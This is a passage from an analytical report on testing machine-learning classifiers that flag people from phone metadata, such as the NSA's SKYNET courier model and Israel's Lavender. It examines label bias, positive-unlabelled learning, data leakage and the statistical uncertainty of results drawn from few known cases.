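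An American air strike in Takhar province, Afghanistan, on 2 September 2010 shows how serious the consequences of this mistake can be. The case involved ordinary phone tracking, with no sign of a classifier. Clark (2011) investigated the strike in *The Takhar attack*, interviewing survivors, Afghan officials and senior officers of the special forces unit responsible. The unit was targeting Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province. According to the passages quoted in emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence*, the unit's analysts noticed that Amin had been calling a number in Kabul, and came to believe that the SIM card for that number had passed to him and that he now called himself Zabet Amanullah.

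Amanullah was a different man, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001 and was helping with a parliamentary election campaign. The strike killed him and nine others. Clark's investigation later found Amin alive in Pakistan, where he said he and Amanullah had spoken by phone two days before the attack. The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'* reports her view that the military could have discovered the mistake by watching election coverage on television or talking to local people. WEKU (2011), a public radio station, reported that US officials maintained that Amin was dead and that Amanullah had been his alias.

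When Clark pressed the officers about the real Amanullah, they replied that they were not tracking a name but "targeting the telephones", as emptywheel quotes them. The strike succeeded if a correct match means the right phone, but it killed the wrong man if the match has to be Muhammad Amin.

Evaluators can estimate the effect of misidentifying a phone's user by treating it as a separate source of error. Suppose a system flags 1,000 phones as having a militant's records and is right about 90% of them, while analysts correctly identify the users of 85%. If the two kinds of error are independent, both judgements are right for 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, or about 77%, of the phones. About 235 people would be wrongly flagged, although a test of the phone records alone would suggest 100. This calculation ignores cases in which the person identified by mistake is also a militant. If another 5% of phones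 change hands between the scoring and the action, the share of correct matches falls to about 73%.

The errors are probably not independent, because militants have more reason than other people to get rid of their phones. David told the London Review of Books that people connected to Hamas's military wing had thrown theirs away and gone underground. Techdirt's *New Whistleblower Reveals NSA Picking Drone Targets Based On Bad Data* quotes a former US drone operator who said targets would put their SIM cards in a bag at meetings, mix them up and each leave with a different one. Such habits make errors about who is using a phone more common among the phones that the model classified correctly.

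In the example, that makes little difference. The joint figure is 75% if every error about a user involves a correctly classified phone, and 85% if the two kinds of error overlap as much as possible. The range is much wider when the two rates are lower. If the phone is correctly classified 70% of the time and correctly tied to its user 60% of the time, assuming independence gives 42%, but the true figure could be from 30% to 60%. An evaluator who has only the two separate rates should report the range, or take a sample of flagged people and check both judgements for each.

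### A checklist for a testable definition

"Linked to Hamas" is hard to test because almost any contact could satisfy it. "Held a post in a unit of Hamas's military wing on the day of scoring" is something that a reviewer with good evidence could find true or false. An evaluator can check a proposed definition by asking:

- Does it describe a fact about a person on a stated date, and not just a resemblance to other people's data?
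- What evidence would show that someone belongs to the class, and what would show that they do not? At least some of it should come from outside the records that produced the score.
- How does it treat former members, unpaid helpers, civilian employees, relatives, minors and journalists? The builders should decide this before they see who gets flagged.
- Do two reviewers who work separately on the same files usually reach the same answer? If they do not, the definition is too vague to support a precise accuracy figure.
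- Is the thing being classified a SIM card, a phone or a person? If the users will act against people, the test has to include the link between each phone and its user, up to the time of action.
- What action is the class supposed to justify, and what further facts does that action require?
- Who can change the definition, and do they record each change? An accuracy figure measured under an old definition does not carry over to a new one.

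## Finding training labels when few cases are known

A classifier can apply a written definition only if someone supplies examples of people who meet it. The Togo team got its examples by surveying thousands of phone users. An agency searching for couriers has to start with the few it knows about, who may not be typical.

### SKYNET's seven known pairs

The 2012 courier deck published by The Intercept describes an experiment with seven positives. Each was a phone number paired with a SIM number, so the seven pairs may represent fewer than seven people. One chart labels some of the al-Qaeda phones "remote comms" and others "local comms". These labels would fit a courier who kept a separate phone for each purpose, although the slides do not show that anyone did. If two of the pairs belonged to one man, his habits had double weight in the model.

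The researchers called these the selectors "that we were provided". Someone else had decided that the users were couriers, and the slides don't show the evidence for this or how each man first came to the agency's attention.

For negatives, the researchers drew selectors at random from Pakistan (100,000 in one experiment) and assumed that none was a target. This assumption is reasonable when couriers are very rare, and nobody keeps a list of confirmed non-couriers to use instead. But the choice of negatives affected the results. In early experiments, the miss rate and the false alarm rate were both 10–20% at the threshold where they were equal. Performance was "much worse" when the negatives were selectors that had been in Pakistan, had stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan, and did not belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four English-speaking partners.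 The slides do not describe the earlier negatives, but they were presumably easier to tell apart from couriers.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had the same shortage of labels. In September 2011 it wrote a book of research problems for mathematicians, which later became public in the same file as GCHQ's *What's the worst that could happen?* (2016). In the book, GCHQ wrote that machine learning had made "surprisingly little impact" at the agency, mainly because training sets were hard to create. Labelling took too much work, or nobody was sure of the right answer, and labels went out of date as people changed how they communicated. GCHQ wanted classifiers that ran on metadata but learned from cases that analysts had settled by examining content, though it warned that the available content was "not randomly selected". The NSA's R6 office was on the distribution list, and the courier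 deck credits staff of R66F, so the SKYNET researchers may have known about the problem.

### Labels from a keyword search

To get more positive examples, the NSA researchers searched Anchory, a database of intelligence reports, for reports from one office that contained the word "courier". According to The Intercept's copy of the deck, they removed numbers that were not mobile phones and kept selectors with "interesting" travel patterns. The slides do not include a count of the remaining selectors. With these labels added, the measured false alarm rate fell from 0.18% to 0.008% at the same 50% miss rate.

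In the step labelled "+ Anchory Selectors" in the results table, the researchers changed the examples from which the model learned and kept the same two test populations. The label appears in the column for training data, and another slide describes "adding selectors from Anchory reports to the training data". It therefore doesn't mean that the researchers scored a narrower population made up of people named in reports.

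A keyword search produces unreliable labels. A report about a courier may also contain the numbers of his brother, his landlord or a man analysts had ruled out. The travel filter probably removed some of these people, but it also made the labels circular, because the model's features include travel.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the search returns 200 mobile numbers and that 40 of them belong to couriers. Half of the couriers have travel patterns that an analyst finds interesting, and so do 30 of the other 160 people. The filter keeps these 50 numbers, which raises the share of real couriers among the labels from 20% to 40%, a sensible reason to use it. But every example now has an interesting travel pattern, although only half of the real couriers do. A model trained on these examples will treat travel as almost essential, so it will tend to miss couriers who stay in one city and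 flag traders who drive between several. If the researchers then test the model on labels that passed through the same filter, it will do well because the test cases resemble the training cases.

The researchers could have reduced this problem by filtering on evidence the model never used, such as what people said in intercepted calls. That would have taken more work, and content was available for far fewer phones.

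### Positive-unlabelled learning

The NSA experiment treated people of unknown status as negatives. Positive-unlabelled learning instead tries to estimate how many of them are positive, which requires users to guess one of the quantities in the calculation. Human Rights Watch, which recognised the method in Colonel Yoav's 2023 talk, argues that on a large population it relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork".

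Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, set out the relation that many later methods use. For each person, x is the list of features, y is 1 if the person is truly positive and 0 if negative, and s is 1 if the person has a label and 0 if not. Only positives have labels, so s = 1 implies y = 1, but a person with s = 0 may be positive or negative.

An ordinary classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled people estimates P(s=1|x), the probability that a person with features x is a known positive. The agency wants P(y=1|x), the probability that the person is a positive at all. The two are related in three steps:

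1. P(s=1|x) = P(s=1 and y=1|x), because only positives have labels.
2. This equals P(y=1|x) × P(s=1|y=1, x), by the definition of conditional probability.
3. If every positive has the same chance of having a label, whatever their features, then P(s=1|y=1, x) is a constant, c = P(s=1|y=1), and so P(s=1|x) = c × P(y=1|x).

The constant c is the share of all positives that the agency knows. The third step requires the known positives to be a random draw from all positives, which Elkan and Noto call the "selected completely at random" assumption. If it holds and the agency knows one courier in five, c is 0.2, and a person with a score of 0.1 has a 50% chance of being a courier. Ranking people does not require c, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged.

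The method can work well. Elkan and Noto created 500 artificial positives and 1,000 negatives and labelled 20% of the positives. Using 20 labelled examples kept for validation, they estimated this share, c, at 0.193, close to the true 0.2. They also tested the method on a protein database in which they had already found the hidden positives by hand, 348 of 4,906 unlabelled records. An intelligence agency rarely has verified labels like these to check its results against.

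Their preferred estimate of c is the classifier's average score on known positives. It is exact only if nobody else has the same features as a positive. Suppose that for every courier there is one vegetable driver with the same kind of phone records. Each such record then has a 50% chance of belonging to a courier, so the classifier gives it a score of c/2. The estimate of c is therefore half the true value, and the estimated number of couriers is twice the true number, because the method counts the drivers as couriers.

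Elkan and Noto's estimate also needs one random sample of the population in which some of the positives have labels. If known positives and unlabelled people come from separate sources, an agency cannot determine from the data how many positives there are, and therefore cannot determine c. The NSA experiment used separate sources, comparing seven pairs supplied from elsewhere with random selectors.

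Suppose the 55 million selectors include either 70 courier phones or 7,000. The same seven are known in both cases, so c is 10% or 0.1%. A random sample of 100,000 selectors would probably contain no courier phones in the first case and about 13 in the second. Since nobody knows which phones those are, they would look like 13 more people who travel. To turn scores into probabilities, the researchers would have to multiply them by 10 in one case and by 1,000 in the other. They could place the seven pairs among all 55 million selectors to learn what share have labels, but estimating the number of couriers from that share would still require the random-draw assumption and a clean separation between couriers and everyone else.

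In its problem book, GCHQ asked whether learning from positives alone could work "with no other constraints". Elkan and Noto had already stated that progress is impossible without some assumption about which positives are labeled.

### Known positives are rarely a random draw

The couriers an agency knows about are not a random sample of all couriers. Some were captured, and these may have been less skilled or have served in areas where the agency's forces operate. Careless couriers are easier to find because they keep one SIM card for years or call a number already under surveillance. Others are known because someone was watching their families or employers for another reason.

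This is a problem for SKYNET, which was meant to find couriers that call chaining misses. If the agency found its seven pairs by call chaining, they were examples of couriers it could already find. In Israel, the senior officer B. told +972 Magazine that the army did not know who the junior operatives were because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. Yet most of the people Lavender marked were supposedly junior. A model trained mainly on well-documented senior men would have had to identify junior men who lived differently.

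How closely an agency watches someone can also affect that person's data. GCHQ noted that a count of zero may mean that its collection missed something, not that nothing happened. People under close watch will tend to have fuller records, so a model could learn to recognise full records and give its top scores to people the agency already watches.

*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves a formula for the resulting distortion. Let e(x), the labelling propensity, be the chance that a positive with features x has a label, and let c be the share of all positives that have labels. The share of labelled positives with features x equals the share of all positives with those features, multiplied by e(x)/c. Types of people whom the agency finds easily are therefore over-represented by that factor.

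In a hypothetical group of 100 couriers, 40 are careless and 60 are discreet. The agency knows 8 of the careless ones (20%) and 2 of the discreet ones (about 3%), so careless couriers make up 80% of the labelled examples but only 40% of the group. If a model detects 90% of careless couriers and 20% of discreet ones, its expected recall on the known couriers is 76%, compared with 48% on all couriers.

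### Research on labels that are not random

One remedy is to give more weight to known positives of a kind that rarely gets labelled. *PUe* (2026) estimates each labelled example's labelling propensity and weights the example by the inverse. In the example above, each careless courier would count as 5 people and each discreet one as 30, which restores the true proportions of 40 and 60. But the two discreet couriers would then represent 60 people, so any oddity in their habits would dominate the result. Reweighting also can't account for a type of courier the agency has never caught, because it has no labelled examples of that type.

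Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, also explain why the propensities cannot be estimated from the labels alone. Someone may lack a label because people like them are rarely positive or because positives like them are rarely found. The data contain only the product of these two probabilities, so a model could swap them and fit the data equally well.

Weng and Engelhard measured the consequences in simulations where some patients have a condition that doctors have not yet diagnosed. The basic version had 4,000 patients. Half had the condition, and half of those were undiagnosed. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and a model trained on every patient's true status scored 0.90.

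| Method | Diagnosis depends on features | Diagnosis is random | Likely positives are diagnosed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models propensity and knows which features affect it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Models propensity without that knowledge | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Assumes random labels | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Treats everyone without a label as a negative | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

When diagnosis was random, even the crude method of treating the undiagnosed as negatives ranked patients as well as possible. When diagnosis was not random, the method that assumed random labels did only slightly better than the crude one. The model that estimated the propensity without outside knowledge did worst, because it tended not to distinguish being a positive from being easy to diagnose. The last column probably best matches the search for couriers, since the busiest couriers have the most reason to be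 careful.

These results suggest that an agency benefits from keeping good records of how it found each known positive, since those records may show which features affected discovery. Even with such records, an agency might not reach an AUC of 0.90, because the model that did was given the exact set of these features and trained on about a thousand labelled positives. Its AUC fell to 0.83 when a larger share of the positives lacked labels.

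Doctors can also wait to see whether a diagnosis appears before labeling a case negative. In a study of autism screening, Weng and Engelhard tested their models on children whose records continued past age nine, and counted those still without a diagnosis as negatives. No comparable waiting period exists for couriers, because a careful one may never be found.

*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* replaces propensities with a new assumption about how positives get their labels, and shows that this assumption is more general than earlier ones. An agency using the method would still have to justify the assumption for its own cases.

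More unlabelled data does not solve the problem. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, a learner needs a minimum number of labelled positives, however many unlabelled examples it has. Halving the tolerated error quadruples that minimum. The result is too general to determine how many labelled couriers the NSA needed, but it does show that 55 million unlabelled phones could not make up for having only seven labelled ones.

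### How hidden positives affect measured error rates

If a tester assumes that all unlabelled people are negatives, any hidden positives whom the classifier flags count as false alarms. Let π be the base rate among unlabelled people and FPR the true false alarm rate. The share of unlabelled people whom the classifier flags is:

flag rate = (1 − π) × FPR + π × recall

Suppose the classifier has 80% recall and flags 1% of unlabelled people, and the tester reports that 1% as the false alarm rate. If π is 0.1%, hidden positives account for 0.08 percentage points of the flag rate and the true false alarm rate is about 0.92%. If π is 1%, they account for 0.8 points and the true rate is about 0.2%.

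*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) shows that testers who know the base rate can correct the usual performance measures for positives hidden among the unlabeled cases. They also need the classifier's recall on those hidden positives, which may differ from its recall on the known ones.

If a classifier flags positives more often than negatives, any positives hidden among the presumed negatives make its measured false alarm rate too high. The NSA's assumption that random Pakistanis were not targets therefore did not make SKYNET's false alarm rate look too low. With 70 courier phones among the 55 million, the effect would be negligible. With 7,000, half of them flagged, hidden couriers would add about 0.006 percentage points, a small part of a measured rate of 0.18% but most of a rate of 0.008%. The effect could be much larger for Lavender, because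 militants were a bigger share of Gaza's population than couriers were of Pakistan's. If 2% of unlabelled residents were militants and the system flagged half of them, the measured false alarm rate would be 1% even if it flagged no one else.

Hidden positives can do more harm in training. In the case with 7,000 courier phones, a training sample of 100,000 supposed negatives would contain about 13 courier phones, nearly twice the number of known couriers. The model could in principle still rank people correctly if the known couriers were a random sample of all couriers. But if they were the careless ones, the model would learn to give discreet couriers low scores.

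### How mislabelled civilians move the boundary

Some labels are wrong, like those of the civil defence workers in Lavender's training data. The source who told +972 Magazine about them argued that even someone who thought the army could lawfully attack those workers should worry that the model would pick out other people who communicate like civilians.

In an invented example, a population of 100,000 includes 1,000 militants, and everyone has one of three patterns of phone use. The agency has identified a random 10% of the militants. The model scores each pattern by the share of people with that pattern who are labeled as militants, and flags every pattern that scores above 1%.

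| Pattern of phone use | People | Militants | Correct labels | Score | Score after adding 20 civil defence workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent contact with known militants | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| Shift work and many emergency calls | 2,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Everything else | 97,000 | 480 | 48 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

With correct labels, the model flags the 1,000 people in the first row, half of whom are militants. When the builders add 20 civil defence workers to the labels, the second row also crosses the threshold. The model then flags 3,000 people, of whom 520 are militants, and precision falls from 50% to 17%. The 20 wrong labels add 1,980 civilians to the list, most of whom the builders had never looked at.

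A test that used the same labels would overstate the improvement. The model originally flagged 50 of 100 labelled people and now flags 72 of 120, so its measured recall rises from 50% to 60%. True recall has risen only from 50% to 52%.

In a real model with hundreds of features, the shift would be more gradual and harder to notice. Its size in Lavender is unknown, because the source did not say how many civil defence workers were in the data or what share of the labels they made up. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* extends its corrections to data in which some cases labelled positive are really negative. But correcting the measured performance does not repair a model already trained on bad labels. The simplest remedy is to review the labelled files before training.

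### Ways to get better labels

| Option | Advantage | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate a random sample of the population | Gives positives and negatives without selection bias | At a base rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 investigations for each positive, nearly all of them into innocent people |
| Find positives through sources unrelated to phone use, such as captured membership records | Avoids choosing labels by the model's own features | Slow; records may be old or include civilian staff |
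| Confirm negatives who resemble positives, such as drivers, traders and reporters | Teaches the model the distinctions that matter most | Intrusive; such a sample cannot give the false alarm rate for the whole population |
| Let the algorithm choose whom analysts check | Uses scarce analysts' time on informative cases | May overlook whole types of positive; many checks are inconclusive |
| Search reports for keywords | Cheap and quick | Many wrong labels; circular if the builders filter the results by a feature in the model |
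| Use officers' feedback on flagged people | Comes from work that officers already do | Says nothing about people below the threshold; the score may influence the officer |
| Reweight the existing positives | Needs no new investigations | Requires knowledge of how the agency found them; cannot represent types it never found |

In active learning, the algorithm chooses which cases to label. GCHQ feared that an algorithm might spend analysts' time on minor refinements and ignore cases that would change the model substantially. It also wondered whether labels chosen to suit one algorithm would be useful to another.

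Checks on suspected couriers can also be inconclusive. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) models a similar problem, in which checking a positive reveals the person's status only some of the time and checking a negative reveals nothing. Similarly, a month of surveillance may catch a courier delivering a letter, but a month in which nothing happens does not clear him. If analysts record every inconclusive check as a negative, they will label hidden couriers as negatives. The paper assumes that a check is equally likely to expose any positive, which is doubtful for people who differ in how carefully they hide.

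Yoav told his audience that his Israeli unit used officers' feedback to improve the algorithm, according to The Jerusalem Post. This feedback is most useful when the officers look at evidence the model did not have. If they look mainly at the score and the features behind it, their approval is added to the training data as if it were new evidence, and the model becomes more confident even though no one has learned more about the people concerned.

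The easiest useful step for an agency with only a handful of positives is to record how it found each one and what evidence supports the label. This takes an analyst a few days and may reveal that the positives all came from one network or one method of discovery. Next, the agency should confirm some difficult negatives, such as ordinary travellers, who are easier to find than couriers. Neither step will supply many more positives, so the agency also needs to find cases through sources other than phone records. It should keep some of these new cases out of training to test the model.

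## Testing on held-out cases

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so a fair test needs cases the model was not trained on. This is difficult for an agency that knows only seven couriers, because every courier it saves for the test is one fewer to learn from. Cross-validation eases the problem by training the model several times, leaving out a different case each time, and scoring each case with the version trained without it. NSA researchers tested SKYNET's courier model this way, and their slides give enough detail to reconstruct most of the procedure.

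### The experiment on seven couriers

The courier deck published by The Intercept describes a test with four steps:

1. Set aside one of the seven pairs of phone and SIM numbers.
2. Train the model to distinguish the other six pairs from random Pakistani selectors (100,000 of them for the random forest), assuming that none of these is a target.
3. Score the pair left out of training.
4. Put it back and repeat with the next pair, until every pair has had a turn.

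This produces seven versions of the model and one score for each courier. The researchers then set the threshold so that it missed half of the couriers. The false alarm rate at this 50% miss rate is the share of random selectors scoring above the threshold.

They also reported the mean reciprocal rank. A courier's reciprocal rank is 1 divided by his place in the list of selectors sorted by score, so first place counts as 1, second as 0.5 and hundredth as 0.01. The mean is presumably the average over the seven couriers.

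The researchers' initial detector averaged the known couriers' features into a single profile and scored other selectors by how close they came to it. They then tried a random forest. The NSA table compares both with random guessing:

| Labels used | Detector | Feature set | False alarms with half the couriers missed | Mean reciprocal rank | Top 500: number tasked | Top 100: number tasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
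| None | Random guessing | None | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Known couriers | Average profile | All | 20% | 1/18,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Known couriers | Average profile | Outgoing | 43% | 1/27,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Known couriers | Random forest | Outgoing | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Known couriers and keyword-search labels | Random forest | Outgoing | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

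"Outgoing" presumably means features computed from outgoing calls and messages. With these features, the average profile was barely better than guessing, and the forest's false alarm rate was more than 200 times lower than the profile's. This may be because the couriers had two kinds of phone, four labelled "remote comms" and three labelled "local comms". A forest can learn to recognise both kinds, but their average may resemble neither.

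The slide reporting "much worse" performance against more realistic non-targets concerns the average-profile detectors, not the forest. Those non-targets resembled the 55 million selectors that the NSA wanted to search, and the table probably uses them too. In the early experiments, the detectors' two error rates were equal at 10–20%. Allowing a detector to miss half of the couriers should lower its false alarm rate below that, so the 43% false alarm rate in the table must come from a harder comparison. If the forest was tested on the same non-targets, its 0.18% is more impressive than the slide might suggest.

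Adding the extra labels improved the false alarm rate but worsened the mean reciprocal rank. This can happen because the false alarm rate depends on the middle-ranked of the seven couriers, while the mean reciprocal rank depends mostly on the one or two ranked highest. For example, the first forest's figures would fit couriers in 3rd, 3rd, 29th and 181st place, with the other three far down the list. (Two couriers can share a place because each has his own version of the model.) The second forest's figures would fit 7th, 8th, 9th and 9th place. An analyst who could check only five phones would do better with the first forest, but one who could check fifty would do better with the second.

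The researchers' final slide gives a false alarm rate of 0.008% and a mean reciprocal rank of "~1/10", but no model in the table achieved both. The forest with the extra labels produced the 0.008%, and the forest without them produced the 1/10.

### Patrick Ball's criticism

The best-known criticism of this test came from Patrick Ball, a data scientist whom Ars Technica consulted. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports that he said there were very few known terrorists with whom to train and test the model. He also said that if the NSA was "using the same records to train the model" and to test it, its assessment of the fit was "completely bullsh*t".

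Ball is right that a classifier should not be tested on the cases it was trained on, but the NSA did not do this with the couriers. The researchers left each pair out of training before scoring it, and Popular Science itself describes training on six couriers and searching for the seventh. Ball's objection, as quoted, therefore does not undermine the miss rate.

The false alarm rate may still have been measured on training data. In Popular Science's account, the algorithm receives the six couriers and "all of the normal patterns" and then has to find the seventh courier. If so, the random selectors served as both training and test cases. The slides list 100,000 random selectors for training and 100,000 for testing, but do not make clear whether they were the same ones.

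Reusing training negatives in the test would matter because a random forest can memorise them. Each tree trains on a random resample containing about 63% of the examples. If a trader's phone looks so much like a courier's that half of the trees trained without him would vote "courier", a fair score for him is 0.5. But if the 63% of trees trained on him all classify him as a negative, and every tree votes, his score falls to 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.18. A held-out courier's score gets no such reduction, so the test would count too few false alarms.

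Avoiding this takes little extra work. *k-fingerprinting* (2015), which uses random forests to recognise websites from patterns in internet traffic, explains that the examples a tree was not trained on can serve as its test cases. The NSA researchers may have scored their negatives this way. They could also have checked for memorisation after running the forest on all 55 million selectors. If well over 0.18% of them scored above the same threshold, the measured false-positive rate was too low. The slides do not report what share of the 55 million did.

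Ball was more measured in a later exchange with SC Magazine. He called random forests a good algorithm but said the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. This criticism is harder to answer than the one about reused records.

### Links between training and test cases

Holding a case out does not help much if the training data still contain information about it. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the features and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan compiled reviews from 17 fields that had found such errors in 329 papers. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where random forests and other complex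 models had seemed to beat logistic regression, an older method. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors. Nobody could have found those errors by reading the papers, and the NSA's slides are much less detailed than a journal article.

The most obvious risk in the courier test is that some of the seven pairs were connected. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, argue that a test should hold out whatever will be new when people use the model. If a hospital wants to diagnose new patients, 600 recordings of brain activity from 30 people count as 30 cases. *REFORMS* (2023), a checklist for research that uses machine learning, also recommends keeping all of one patient's samples together, in either the training set or the test set.

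If some couriers carried one "remote" and one "local" phone, the seven phones could have belonged to as few as four men. Holding out one of a man's phones would then leave the record of his journeys from his other phone in the training data. A good result would show that the model can find a known courier's second phone, which is useful, but not that it can find a courier unknown to the agency.

The extra labels create a similar risk. They came from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and some of those reports may well have been about the seven known couriers. Unless the researchers removed all of these men's numbers, the training data could have included a held-out phone or another phone used by the same man.

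A phone the model had trained on, or a near-copy of one, should rank first or very close to it. If the mean reciprocal rank covers all seven couriers, neither forest ranked any of them first, because a single first place would have raised the mean to at least 1/7. Exact duplicates between the training and test data are therefore unlikely. Looser links, such as two couriers who travelled the same route for the same employer, remain possible and could account for some of the improvement from 0.18% to 0.008%.

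The researchers also do not appear to have tested the model on a later period or on a different network of couriers. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found that mixing earlier and later cases at random raised the measured AUC (ranking accuracy) by an average of 0.023 on 14 datasets with real timestamps. The effect was close to zero where nothing had really changed over time. Couriers who change their habits to avoid detection are probably a harder case than most of those datasets.

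A classifier can also fail in a new setting. Kapoor and Narayanan cite models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital but did not work on images from another, because the hospitals produced them slightly differently. All seven pairs were linked to al-Qaeda's senior leadership, so the couriers may have shared routes or instructions. Couriers who served another leader in another region might have used their phones differently.

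### Trying several models on the same couriers

The charts in the deck compare four versions of the average-profile detector and two of the random forest. The researchers then added the extra labels and tested again on the same seven couriers. In *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026), researchers similarly scored hundreds of models on one set of test cases. They warned that these were not hundreds of independent evaluations, but noted that reusing the cases need not inflate the results if nobody uses them to choose a model. The NSA researchers seem to have moved from an "initial detector" to better ones after seeing their test results, so some inflation is likely.

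Roth estimated this effect by comparing correct and flawed procedures on 2,047 datasets. Choosing the best of several models by their test results raised the measured AUC by 0.040 on average, and the scores were too high in 92% of the datasets. Luck affects the scores less as datasets grow. The NSA's dataset was large, but it contained only seven positives, so a version could rank higher because it happened to fit one courier.

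However, luck in choosing a version cannot explain the forest's overall success. If the forest had ranked phones at random, the chance of three or more of seven unrelated couriers landing in the top 0.18% would be about two in ten million. Trying a dozen versions would still leave that chance very small. The forest was clearly detecting something that distinguished these phones from randomly chosen ones. It could have been simply frequent travel between certain cities, which is also common among traders and drivers.

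In their Ars Technica article, Grothoff and Porup objected to the sampling. Few people in a random sample of 100,000 from a population of 55 million know each other, whereas the known couriers may be closely connected. A model could rely on this difference in the test and then do much worse on the whole population, where ordinary people are connected too.

The objection is serious if the researchers first drew the sample and then counted only calls among the people in it. Someone with 50 contacts would have an average of 0.09 of them in the sample, and so would usually appear to have none. If the researchers computed the features from each phone's complete records, sampling would not change anyone's values. Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013) shows how different the two approaches can be. Among hundreds of volunteers who shared their phone records, only one pair had called each other, but their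 complete records linked over 90% of them in a single network, partly through hubs that many people had called.

The features shown in the courier deck include the number of towers a phone appeared at and its average number of incoming calls per day. Both come from a single phone's records, and the researchers stressed that they did not use call chaining. The objection is therefore probably weak for this model, but the deck does not list all 80 features, and some of the others may have measured connections between phones.

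McQuillan reports in *Algorithmic paranoia and the convivial alternative* that Grothoff and Porup also pointed out that random forests tend to overfit, or learn quirks of the training examples that do not hold for new cases. A forest that overfits to six couriers will tend to miss the seventh, so testing it on the held-out seventh already lowers its score. Overfitting would make the results look too good only if the training and test cases were linked or the researchers reused the negatives.

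A known flaw in tests that leave out a single case should have made the NSA's results look worse than they were. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that removing one positive makes positives slightly rarer in the training data, which tends to lower the score of the case left out. On random data, where a fair test should give an AUC of 0.5, leaving out one case at a time gave an average of 0.23 for logistic regression and 0.48 for random forests. The effect on the NSA's random forest was therefore probably small, although the simulations did not include positives as rare as six in 100,000. The agency also trained each version of the forest on one fewer courier than it had, which would have lowered the results a little more.

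### The uncertainty that comes from seven cases

A threshold cannot miss exactly half of seven couriers. The closest it can come is to catch three (43%) or four (57%), unless the researchers estimated a point in between. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true recall values reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 10% to 82% for three caught and from about 18% to 90% for four.

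Even catching all seven couriers would leave a lot of doubt about the model's true recall. A model with a true recall of 59% would catch all seven about 2.5% of the time (0.59⁷), so the 95% confidence interval for seven out of seven goes down to 59%.

When recall is near 50%, the margin of error on either side is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ number of positives)

The margin of error is 37 percentage points with seven positives and 10 points with about 100. Reducing it to 5 points would require nearly 400 positives. Roth cites brain-imaging research that also found error bars of about 10 points with 100 cases.

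These calculations assume that the couriers are independent and drawn at random from those the agency wants to find. If the seven phones belonged to four men and the model caught two of them, the interval would run from 7% to 93%. If the known couriers were easier to find than the others, the true recall could lie outside the interval. A common shortcut estimates the uncertainty from how much results vary between rounds of cross-validation, but this can also be misleading. In Roth's experiments, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true value only 55% of the time.

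False alarms are easier to measure, because the researchers had 100,000 presumed non-targets. A rate of 0.18% means 180 false alarms, with a 95% interval of about 0.15% to 0.21%. A rate of 0.008% means 8, with an interval of about 0.003% to 0.016%.

However, those intervals apply to a fixed threshold, and the NSA researchers set theirs by the scores of the couriers in the middle of the seven. A different seven couriers would have given a different threshold. With only seven, a 95% confidence interval for the median score of all couriers has to run from the best score to the worst. The false alarm rate at a true 50% miss rate could therefore be anywhere between the rates at those two scores, and those rates may differ by a factor of thousands.

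The apparent gain from the extra labels is just as fragile. The false alarm rate fell from 0.18% to 0.008% because the middle courier moved from about 181st to about 9th in the list. The change in mean reciprocal rank is even less informative. A single courier dropping from second place to fourth would lower it by (0.5 − 0.25) ÷ 7, or 0.036, which is more than the whole difference between 1/9.9 and 1/14 (0.030).

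### Tasked selectors among the top scorers

In another check, which did not depend on recognising the seven couriers, the researchers ran the forests on all 55 million selectors and counted how many of the top scorers the NSA had already tasked, or marked for surveillance. With the extra labels, the NSA had already tasked 21 of the top 500 and 6 of the top 100. Random selection would have produced averages of 0.64 and 0.13. The researchers described the result for the top 100 as a 46-fold improvement.

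Chance does not explain the 21 tasked selectors, but it could easily explain the "7x improvement" that the researchers reported for the forest without the extra labels. That figure is based on one tasked selector in the top 100, and random selection would find at least one about 12% of the time. The same forest's 5 tasked selectors in the top 500 are better evidence, because random selection would find at least that many only about once in 2,000 tries.

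Another possible explanation is that the top scorers included phones the forest had trained on. The researchers did not say whether they removed these before counting. The results without the extra labels suggest that they removed the seven known couriers. A forest trained on all seven should have ranked them near the top, and the NSA had presumably tasked most of them, yet the top 100 contained only one tasked selector. If the researchers did not also remove the extra labels before the second count, many of the 21 could be phones whose numbers they had taken from intelligence reports.

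Even without this problem, agreement with earlier suspicion does not confirm it, because the agency may have tasked a phone for some of the same features that give it a high score. According to the second deck in The Intercept, analysts could narrow their travel queries to phones one or two calls away from a tasked selector. If the NSA tasked some phones because of searches like these, the forest may have learned the agency's search criteria.

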